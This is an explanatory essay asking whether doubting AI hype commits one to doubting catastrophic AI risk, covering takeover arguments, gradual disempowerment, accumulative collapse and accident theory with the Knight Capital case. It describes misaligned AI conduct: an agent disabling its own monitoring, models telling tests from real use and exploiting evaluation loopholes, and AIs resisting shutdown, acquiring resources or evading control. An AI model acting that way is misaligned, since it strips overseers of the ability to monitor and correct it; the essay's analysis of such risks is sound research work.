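# Whether rejecting AI hype requires rejecting catastrophic AI risk

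## What do "hype", "doom" and "modest capability" mean in this dispute?

Many company founders and investors expect artificial intelligence (AI) systems to match or outdo people at most intellectual work and remake the economy within a few years. Some researchers, and some of the same founders, warn that such systems could kill vast numbers of people or leave humanity unable to control its own future. Some journalists and academic critics of the technology industry, including the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna in their 2025 book *The AI Con*, reject both predictions. In its simplest form, their argument is that promises of all-powerful AI and warnings of AI doom rest on the same exaggerated premise about the technology's power, so anyone who rejects the hype must also reject the doom.

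An early version of the one-package claim appears in New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, published soon after a 2023 open letter called for a halt to AI development. *AI Hype and Panic* notes that Elon Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried, two businessmen known for grandiose promises, also prominently warned of an AI apocalypse, and it traces the idea to LessWrong, a web forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. The argument is mainly about where the belief comes from, and the article concedes that an odd origin does not make the belief wrong. A shared origin is not enough to establish the one-package claim, which holds only if the warnings fail once a person rejects the inflated view of AI's power. Whether they do depends on which inflated view the person rejects and how large a disaster the warning concerns.

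### Four things a person may reject as hype

Hype means claims about what AI can do, or soon will do, that go beyond the evidence. A capability skeptic thinks that current AI, or AI in the coming years, is much less capable than its makers say. Capability skeptics can differ widely in what they criticize.

Exaggerated claims about present systems are the easiest to check. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, collects several. GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam. That shows little about its ability to practise law, because the exam rewards recall, while the hardest legal work has no single correct answer. Another example is a sepsis prediction tool from the health-software company Epic, which looked accurate in internal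 validation but missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so during validation the tool nearly had the answer already.

Short timelines to human-level AI are a separate matter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls the abilities of current models impressive but disputes forecasts such as *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research and rapidly improves itself.

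Forecasts of rapid economic change can be wrong even if forecasts of AI progress are right. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting firms to adopt those products, and they expect adoption to take decades. They cite electricity as a precedent. It had little effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until factory owners had redesigned their buildings and their work around it. They argue that this reasoning applies however fast AI methods improve. A study they cite found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

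The last issue is whether superintelligence is possible, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Narayanan and Kapoor call the idea "incoherent as usually conceptualized", though they do expect AI far more advanced than today's. The New Lines writer doubts that AI is anywhere near a "nonhuman mind" and adds that chatbots are not conscious. Consciousness has little bearing on the dispute, since a program can find a flaw in a bank's software whether or not it has experiences.

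Someone can make one of these four rejections without making all of them. An economist can expect slow adoption and still think superintelligence likely within a generation. An engineer who finds today's agents (AI models set up to take actions with software tools over many steps) clumsy may have no view about AI in 2050. Doubting that superintelligence is possible at all is a much stronger position than doubting a sales pitch, and evidence against the sales pitch does little to support the stronger position.

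### Three sizes of harm

Some speakers use "doom" to mean human extinction, and others use it to mean any disaster with a heavy death toll. Catastrophic risk, a broad term, is the risk that a single event or process will cause mass deaths or comparable damage, up to and including extinction. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

Mass-casualty events are at the lower end of the scale, and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, sets a numerical threshold for them. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property loss or damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one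 of three things: giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

The figure of 50 is a political choice. The California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier draft gives the figure as 100 people, and its analysis of the amended bill gives it as 50. The phrase "expert-level" matters more for the one-package claim, because it shows that legislators could define an AI catastrophe without assuming a machine more capable than a good weapons scientist. Their definition covers expert help with a weapon, but it seems to exclude a cyberattack in which a hacker closely directs a model, however many people the attack hurts.

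A global catastrophe is far larger, on the scale of a pandemic or nuclear war that kills millions of people in many countries. Extinction is larger still, and it is a different kind of harm because nobody is left to recover.

Suppose that an unsupervised AI agent breaks into the controls of a water plant, and 60 people are seriously poisoned but survive. Under the Californian definition this is a catastrophe, although nobody has died. Two people might both expect such an event within ten years and nothing worse. Asked whether AI will cause a catastrophe, one says yes, thinking of the statute, and the other says no, thinking of extinction. Much of the dispute over "doom" is like this, with people expecting the same events but defining the word differently. This matters for the one-package claim because a skeptic's reasons for dismissing extinction may not apply to the poisoning.

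### Misuse, accident and misalignment

Harm can also arise in different ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which reviews the evidence with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, provides the most widely endorsed classification. It divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use, which most writers call misuse, is harm that a person does deliberately with the help of AI, such as fraud, a cyberattack or work on a biological weapon. Systemic risks, such as lost jobs or weakened critical thinking, are slow and diffuse, and few people on either side have them in mind when they argue about doom.

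The dispute over hype requires separating two kinds of malfunction. The first is a reliability failure, when a system fabricates information, writes faulty code or gives misleading advice, such as a medical assistant recommending ten times the right dose. Any resulting harm is an accident, caused by a system that failed or that people trusted too much. The second is loss of control, when AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Its most discussed cause is misalignment, which means that a system pursues an aim its developers and users did not intend. An agent that switches off its own monitoring because the monitoring slows its task is misaligned, though it may do the task very well. Incompetence makes accidents more likely, but a misaligned system becomes more dangerous as it becomes more competent.

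Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control, but their evidence ends in December 2025. They also reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, neither of which requires superintelligence.

Both sides more or less share these terms. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the risks into accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment. Both contributed to the 2026 report, Kapoor in its writing group and Narayanan as a senior adviser. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists to warn of extinction, also contributed.

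### The modest capability assumption

The modest capability assumption is that AI gives at most expert-level help, stays unreliable and does not become superintelligent. It is a substantial concession to the skeptic, made for the sake of argument, and would be false as a description of AI in late 2026.

The modest-capability assumption is a test for arguments that AI could cause catastrophe. If an argument still works with AI this weak, a person can reject every item of hype above and still accept the argument, so the one-package claim is wrong in that case. If an argument fails under the assumption, it may still be sound, but its defenders must separately show that AI is or will be more powerful than the assumption allows.

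AI has most clearly exceeded the assumption of modest capability in software and mathematics. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

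Forecasters who follow the field closely have underestimated its progress. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year. By early March a new model had already reached about 12 hours, up from five, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

AI has solved mathematical problems that human experts had not. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture and that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Both proofs have versions for the proof-checking program Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted that month.

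### What a skeptic must concede, and what remains open

This contradicts two older skeptical claims. The first was that language models only retrieve and recombine what people have already written. That was a fair objection to bar exam results, but nobody had written a proof of VP ≠ VNP for a model to retrieve. The second was that agents lose track of a task after a few minutes. A skeptic in late 2026 has to grant that AI does long, original work where a computer or an expert can check the answer, and that it is getting better at such work fast.

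The trend is more trustworthy than the exact numbers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between human testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting METR's 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found in data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems that tasks that take a person two minutes and tasks that take thirty are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

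The skeptic's strongest remaining argument is that AI agents are unreliable. An agent with a 27-hour horizon fails at about half of all tasks of that length, and real work is messier than a test. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set priorities and judged results. The company's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, was more sober. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of trained models. Both accounts can be true, since an agent may complete some jobs of several days and still fail at half of the shorter ones. Such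 an agent is too unreliable to be put in charge of something that must not fail.

Naam estimates the gap. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times longer than those OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times longer than those Google measured on its own. Naam considers the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. The comparison also leaves out Anthropic, which has published less. Even so, a factor of 33 is hard to explain away entirely. The gap also fits what Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found at the research group Epoch AI. Six models, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index, attempted real tasks from its staff, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

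Models' judgment is weaker still, but improving. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR now rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below" a year earlier. A skeptic who relies only on models' poor judgment is therefore relying on a limitation that is shrinking.

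It is harder for an outsider to settle whether AI is already speeding up its own development. As summarized in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal evidence and concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A reader may reasonably give the conclusion some weight without fully accepting it.

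The economic effect is also an open question, since an AI's ability to write proofs in Lean does not by itself change how a hospital or an insurance firm works. Narayanan and Kapoor go further, arguing that AI's risks, like its benefits, come mainly from deployment, so slow adoption limits both. This is plausible for accidents in hospitals or power stations, but much less so for misuse, because a single attacker with access to a capable model does not have to wait for anyone else to adopt it.

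## Which arguments for catastrophe need very powerful AI, and which do not?

A lone attacker can do harm with a model no better than a human expert, but the takeover argument, the best-known argument for AI doom, depends on far more powerful AI. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) states the argument in two premises: AI will become extremely powerful (the capability premise), and extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity (the danger premise). More cautious versions add "probably" to the danger premise and count permanent disempowerment, as well as extinction, as destruction.

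People who dismiss AI doom as hype usually deny that AI will become very powerful. If they are right, the takeover argument fails. Other arguments for catastrophe don't depend on that premise, though they vary considerably in how capable AI would have to be.

### How the takeover argument works

The danger premise starts from how developers make AI. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that engineers do not write a model's behavior line by line. They let a training process adjust billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the model will do. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a system to succeed also makes it behave as though it wants to succeed, much as a chess engine behaves as though it wants to win. The goals that training produces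 may not be the ones the developers intended. Similarly, evolution favored people who survived and had children, but those people now crave ice cream. On this view, a superintelligence with strange goals would have little use for humanity and would easily win a conflict with it.

An AI with strange goals would not necessarily come into conflict with people. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the argument that it would to two theses of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that AIs with very different goals would have reason to take the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these steps help achieve almost any goal. In Bostrom's example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills people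 because they might turn it off, or because their bodies contain material it can use.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disagreements about AI risk, found the argument from misaligned superintelligence in 14 chains of reasoning by 12 speakers. A simpler argument, that people cannot control anything much more intelligent than themselves, appeared in six chains by four speakers. Both arguments assume AI far more capable than people.

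According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence at some point because companies are trying to build it and would profit from it, because AI could automate AI research, and because no law of physics forbids it. They do not fear any existing system and spend little time on dates. Showing that a current chatbot is overrated therefore does not refute their reasons for expecting superintelligence.

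Kraus's own doubts mostly concern the danger premise. Alignment may be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares think, especially if weaker AI systems help with the research. A misaligned superintelligence might fail to take over, since it would face billions of people and perhaps billions of other AI agents, and people could use cheap models to monitor it for signs of scheming. Society may also react to accidents and disruptions long before such a system exists. Someone can hold all these doubts and still believe every forecast the AI companies make, so accepting the hype does not commit them to expecting catastrophe. The question for the one-package claim is whether rejecting the hype commits someone to thinking that AI will not cause one.

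### What remains when the capability premise fails

Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways the takeover argument could fail, which they call "survival stories". In the technical plateau story, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In the cultural plateau story, humanity bans the research. In the alignment story, AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying people. In the oversight story, people reliably detect and disable any AI whose goals would lead it to destroy them. Someone who doubts that AI will become very powerful is in effect counting on the technical plateau.

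Winning that bet would defeat the takeover argument without disproving its conclusion. An engineer who shows that no earthquake will strike a dam has answered the argument that an earthquake will break it, but the dam may still fail in a flood. To find out how much danger is left, one has to add up the cases:

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe | powerful AI) + P(modest AI) × P(catastrophe | modest AI)

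The vertical bar means "given". Modest AI is AI that fits the modest capability assumption, powerful AI is anything beyond it, and their probabilities add up to 100%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 10% given powerful AI and 1% given modest AI. Someone who thinks powerful AI has a 50% chance of arriving gets a total risk of 5% + 0.5% = 5.5%. A skeptic who puts that chance at 10% gets 1% + 0.9% = 1.9%. The skeptic is right to worry less, by a factor of nearly three, but almost half of the skeptic's remaining risk comes from modest AI. If the chance of powerful AI is below one in eleven, modest AI accounts for most of the risk. Someone certain that powerful AI will never arrive would still put the total at 1%.

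The one-package claim therefore holds only if the last term of the formula is near zero. If modest AI carried no risk, lowering the chance of powerful AI from 50% to 10% would lower the total risk from 5% to 1%, and the total would be zero for someone sure that powerful AI will never come.

How close the risk from modest AI is to zero depends heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. California's threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the word for a disaster that affects about a tenth of the world's population, or more than 800 million people. A 1% risk from modest AI looks low for an event at California's threshold but high for one that affects 800 million people. For extinction,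 the risk from modest AI may be so small that it is nearly right to say that rejecting AI hype requires rejecting the risk.

The formula also does not show that its parts are connected. Evidence that AI is unreliable leads a skeptic to lower the chance of powerful AI, but it may also be a reason to raise the risk given modest AI, since unreliable AI causes more accidents, at least if people keep installing it. A world with only modest AI would also lack some help against other catastrophes. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that safe and powerful AI could automate many measures against them.

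### How sure a skeptic would have to be

Cappelen and colleagues' own calculation covers only existential risk. They treat the four survival stories as layers of protection, so AI destroys humanity only if every layer fails. Someone who gives each layer a 50% chance of working, if the earlier ones have failed, gets a risk of 6.25%. With a 10% chance per layer, the risk is about 66%, and with a 90% chance, it is 0.01%.

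In the model, capability skepticism alone lowers the risk substantially, but not to a level most people would ignore. If someone with even odds on every layer raises the chance of a technical plateau from 50% to 90%, the risk falls from 6.25% to 1.25%. To bring it down to one in ten thousand with the other three layers still at even odds, that person would have to be 99.92% sure of the plateau. Few of the reasons people give for doubting AI could support that much confidence, and poor performance on office work certainly could not.

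These figures are only as reliable as the four guesses behind them, and multiplying the guesses magnifies any disagreement about them. The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that the list of survival stories may be incomplete, since well-behaved AI systems might keep dangerous ones in check. In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, but they doubt that the bound is far too high.

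### How powerful is "extremely powerful"?

Cappelen and colleagues define extremely powerful systems as ones with the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. By that definition, modest AI could never threaten humanity's survival, because any AI that did would count as extremely powerful. They accept this consequence in their replies, where they say they would not call it a technical plateau if fairly weak AI led to human extinction over hundreds of years.

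The definition works for a list of ways to survive, but for extinction it would make the one-package claim true by wording alone. A skeptic who shows that AI falls short of its makers' promises has not shown that it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, and there is no good reason to assume that the two thresholds are the same. The formula therefore needs a definition of modest AI that doesn't mention danger.

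Even a takeover may not need superintelligence. Some philosophers doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea, because intelligence may consist of many separate abilities that do not add up to a single quantity. In reply, Bostrom imagines a mind that has ordinary human thoughts a trillion times faster, and Cappelen and colleagues repeat his example. They also describe "supernumerosity", in which millions of AI systems, each about as able as a person, run much of the economy and many weapons, and then come into conflict with people. The objection that superintelligence is incoherent does not apply to this version. It does go beyond the modest capability assumption, though, because people should not, and probably would not, hand over so much to systems that stayed unreliable.

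*ARCHES* goes further and argues that AI could become a source of existential risk without being superintelligent, general or even at human level. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree that people can lose control of limited systems if they deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions. But they say extinction needs a separate argument, because evidence that AI can cause severe disruption does not explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail. People live in many places and in very different circumstances, and some would adapt.

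Some researchers think extinction by superintelligent AI is very unlikely but that less capable AI could still cause a catastrophe. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call extinction by a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely. They argue that AI would depend on people for electricity, chips and raw materials until the whole supply chain was automated, which would take a long time and give people many chances to intervene. But they also write that AI could accidentally kill perhaps millions of people, for instance through nuclear weapons systems, and that flawed AI is more likely to do this than superintelligent AI.

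### Catastrophe by accumulation

The takeover argument is about what Kasirzadeh calls a decisive existential risk, meaning an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with accumulative existential risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change is similar in that emissions that each have little effect can together push the climate past a point of no return.

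The mechanism comes from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A small disturbance spreads through a network, as when one power station's failure overloads the next. Feedback then amplifies the disturbance. Near a critical threshold, a shock that the system would once have absorbed can make it collapse. Kasirzadeh applies this to the economy, politics and the military, which are so closely connected that damage to one weakens the others.

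Kasirzadeh's illustrative scenario, set in 2040, is called the "perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of its elements: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In it, fake videos and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments watch nearly everyone. Automation has eliminated close to 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 without creating enough new ones.

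The storm scenario does not involve superintelligence, and several parts of it need only the modest capability assumption. Convincing fakes, mass surveillance and hacked appliances are well within reach of unreliable systems. The job losses require more capable AI, because in the scenario AI maintains and improves itself and also does creative work. Laboratories with little expertise may also need more from AI than some expert advice, though this is disputed. The modest capability assumption therefore weakens the scenario but does not rule it out.

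Kasirzadeh takes the harms in the scenario from research on the social harms of AI, including work on language models by Emily Bender and colleagues. Critics of hype like Bender present such harms as the real problem and talk of doom as a distraction from it. But if these harms can add up to a collapse, taking them seriously is a reason to take at least one kind of existential risk seriously. The argument is weakest in showing that they can add up that far. It is easy to believe that AI could damage elections, jobs and trust at the same time, but much harder to show that society could never recover, and the scenario illustrates a permanent collapse more than it establishes that one could happen.

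Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a related objection to Kasirzadeh's account, in which all the feedback makes matters worse. In real societies, people also notice trouble, organize against it and change course, so a forecast that leaves out strikes, bans and political backlash will overstate the danger. Jedlička still thinks conflict over AI could be highly disruptive, and that the expectation of superintelligence could set it off even if superintelligence never arrives. Newport, in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, similarly argues that AI companies' belief in superintelligence can do real damage even if scaling up language models will never produce it. In both cases, belief in the hype contributes to the danger, and showing that the hype is false does not remove it.

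### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slow route to catastrophe in which nothing has to collapse. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot run without people. In the United States, labor has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs people to staff the police.

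Firms and governments depend less on people once AI can do their jobs better and more cheaply. Firms that keep people in charge lose to competitors that hand control to AI. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, much as some oil states can ignore their citizens. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay well off but no longer decide much. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to buy necessities, and humanity might eventually die out. Both outcomes could occur without any AI system plotting against people, even if every system does exactly what its owner asks.

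Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed the profits and shared them out, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them, so the problem would only move. Jedlička's complaint about missing resistance also applies here, but less strongly, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and argue that competition would push aside those who resist. That argument seems more convincing for a firm than for a large country whose voters are angry.

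The argument for gradual disempowerment needs very powerful AI, though not superintelligence or a misaligned agent. It assumes that AI can outcompete people at almost everything, including running companies, governing and providing companionship. AI could reach that level without a sudden leap in ability, but it would have to reach it. An assistant that still needs an expert to check its work leaves the expert with a job, an income and some bargaining power, so the argument fails under the modest capability assumption.

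In their replies, Cappelen and colleagues point out that AI systems might gather power over many years and then destroy humanity all at once, while a sudden nuclear escalation might leave survivors living at subsistence level. So the capabilities an argument requires of AI are a better guide to whether it survives the skeptic's doubts than the speed of events.

### Why doubts about timelines and language models only postpone the takeover argument

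Much skepticism about AI is about when powerful AI will arrive. Someone may put the chance of powerful AI at 10% by 2040 but at 50% by 2100. That person should then put the chance of catastrophe at 1.9% by 2040 and 5.5% by 2100, if the invented risks used earlier stay fixed. They can call current warnings premature and still expect the danger to come.

Delay is valuable because it gives researchers time to work on alignment and governments time to prepare. If the extra decades halved the risk from powerful AI, from 10% to 5%, the figure for 2100 would fall from 5.5% to 3%. The late arrival of powerful AI would therefore weaken the takeover argument somewhat, but cannot refute it.

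Skeptics have also argued that scaling up language models, the technology behind today's chatbots and agents, will not produce the ability to plan, and that developers will run out of human-written text to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues answer that such obstacles may matter for the next few decades but hardly for the next few thousand years, the period they consider. Considering such a long period makes the capability premise much easier to defend, but less useful to a legislator deciding what to do this year.

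Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety, agrees more with skeptics than with most of his colleagues about the limits of language models, yet he is among the more pessimistic people in the field about AI risk. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of system, "brain-like AGI", rather than from scaled-up language models. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities.) He estimates that probably more than 95% of the people who work on AI alignment, safety and governance disagree with him on this.

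The fact that nobody has found a much more powerful kind of AI is only weak evidence that none is possible. Byrnes concedes in *Foom & Doom 1* that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, but he gives exceptions, including the "torpedo bat", a reshaped baseball bat that caught on in 2025. The bat supports that point, though it proves little about superintelligence. A larger difficulty is that nobody can test a forecast about a machine that doesn't exist yet. Good behavior by current models is also weak evidence against the forecast. In a later *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, the interviewer had been surprised by how capable Anthropic's Claude Code had become while remaining friendly and open to correction. Byrnes still put the probability of doom high, because he expected the next generation of AI to be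 a different kind of AI.

Skeptics and pessimists each accuse the other of misusing Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. Richards and colleagues see this mistake in treating AI extinction as a global priority, since an infinite loss can make any tiny probability look decisive. Byrnes agrees that AI might stall for 30 years, but thinks that refusing to prepare for a danger because it is not guaranteed is the opposite mistake. Which criticism applies depends on how likely powerful AI is to arrive this century. If the chance were one in a billion, Richards and colleagues would be right to give it little attention, but the comparison with Pascal does not work if the chance is 10% or more.

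### Which arguments survive which doubts

How skepticism affects these arguments depends on which kind of hype a person rejects. If claims about today's models are overstated, that has no bearing on a takeover by future models, but it reduces the risk of misuse, because a model that is worse than advertised gives an attacker less help. Overstated claims may also increase the risk of accidents, because people who believe them will trust the models too much. Slow economic adoption limits accidents more than misuse. It would hold back a takeover by millions of AI workers but would not stop a superintelligence inside a laboratory. The last row of the table combines all the doubts into the modest capability assumption. Under that assumption, the accident argument holds only if unreliable systems with enough authority can cause a catastrophe, and the misuse argument holds only if expert-level help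 is enough to cause one.

| What a person rejects | Takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Accumulative collapse | Accidents | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated claims about present systems | Stands | Stands | Stands | Stands | Weakens for now |
| Short timelines to human-level AI | Weakens (comes later) | Weakens (comes later) | Weakens | Stands | Stands if expert-level help is enough |
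| Rapid economic change | Weakens if it relies on many AI workers | Weakens (comes later) | Weakens | Weakens | Stands |
| The possibility of superintelligence | Falls, except for the version with millions of human-level systems | Stands | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Anything beyond modest capability | Falls | Falls | Weakens | Stands if unreliable AI has enough authority | Stands if expert-level help is enough |

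## Can unreliable AI cause a catastrophe if it is given enough authority?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, entrepreneur and critic of AI hype, made a clear version of the accident argument in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (March 2023). He wrote that large language models had little to do with artificial general intelligence and agreed with the AI researcher Yann LeCun that they were an "off-ramp" on the road to it. He worried instead about "mediocre AI", meaning unreliable AI that many people use and keep connecting to more of the world.

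Marcus argues that the harm something can do depends less on its intelligence than on its power, which is often a matter of access. People of ordinary intelligence have caused all kinds of trouble, and in principle one fool with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. The company Adept had just raised $350 million to let language models operate any software tool, although the models regularly made things up. Marcus does not claim to know how likely a disaster is, and he mentions 1% only as a thought experiment.

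Most of the ways the essay says AI could cause mass death involve misuse, such as terrorists using language models to provoke a nuclear war or spread a pathogen. Marcus gives a good reason to fear unreliable systems with a lot of access, but he does not explain how a malfunction alone could kill many people.

Like Marcus, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the risk depends on how much power an AI has, not how intelligent it is. They differ from him mainly over whether organizations will give power to unreliable systems.

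### Why ordinary parts can produce a disaster

In *Normal Accidents*, a book that predates today's AI by decades, the sociologist Charles Perrow explained how malfunctions become disasters in systems with two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. The second is tight coupling, which means that the system has so little slack that an error spreads before anyone has time to understand it. Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in a system with both properties, however good its safety devices. He called them normal because they follow from how the system's parts fit together, even if no part is especially bad and no operator is reckless. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper from the research organization RAND, applies Perrow's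 theory to AI agents.

Testing does not solve the problem, because engineers can test every part of a system and perhaps most pairs of parts, but not every combination. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. When an untested combination fails, what happens next depends on how tightly the parts are coupled. A misdirected sack of letters in a post office sits on the floor until somebody notices it, while a wrong reading in a chemical plant can start a reaction that nobody can stop.

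Jackson argues that AI agents make both properties worse because they behave unpredictably, act very fast and are added to systems that are already complex. Jackson concludes that AI accidents are inevitable. However, the damaging incidents that Jackson and a colleague sketched in earlier work cost between millions and billions of dollars, and Jackson places all of them well below a national or global catastrophe. Perrow's theory gives a reason to expect accidents, but how many people they kill depends on what the failing system controls.

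### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2012. On August 1 of that year, it lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of its order router, a program with no intelligence that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, reconstructed the failure in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

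The trouble began in 2003, when Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg had a counter that stopped it once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, since nobody was using it. In July 2012 Knight added new code for a New York Stock Exchange program and reused the software switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

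From about 8:01 on the morning of August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the market opened at 9:30, orders that reached the eighth server switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and so kept trading. It made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 small customer orders. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then started running Power Peg as well. Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute, and by the end it had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

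None of the early mistakes did any damage alone, and the abandoned code sat on the servers for nine years without causing harm. Knight had safeguards, but they could not stop the router. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the software that sent the orders. The monitoring screen relied on a person to notice a problem, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The SEC wrote that the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

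A simple program did all this damage because it could spend the firm's money without anyone's approval, which supports Marcus's point about access. The case fits Perrow's theory less neatly, because the SEC found that a simple double-check of the servers could have prevented the loss, and an inevitable accident should not be so easy to prevent. A defender of Perrow could reply that some other combination of faults would have caused a similar loss at Knight later. Ten months earlier, the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on leftover test data, and it had fixed that one fault without reviewing its other controls.

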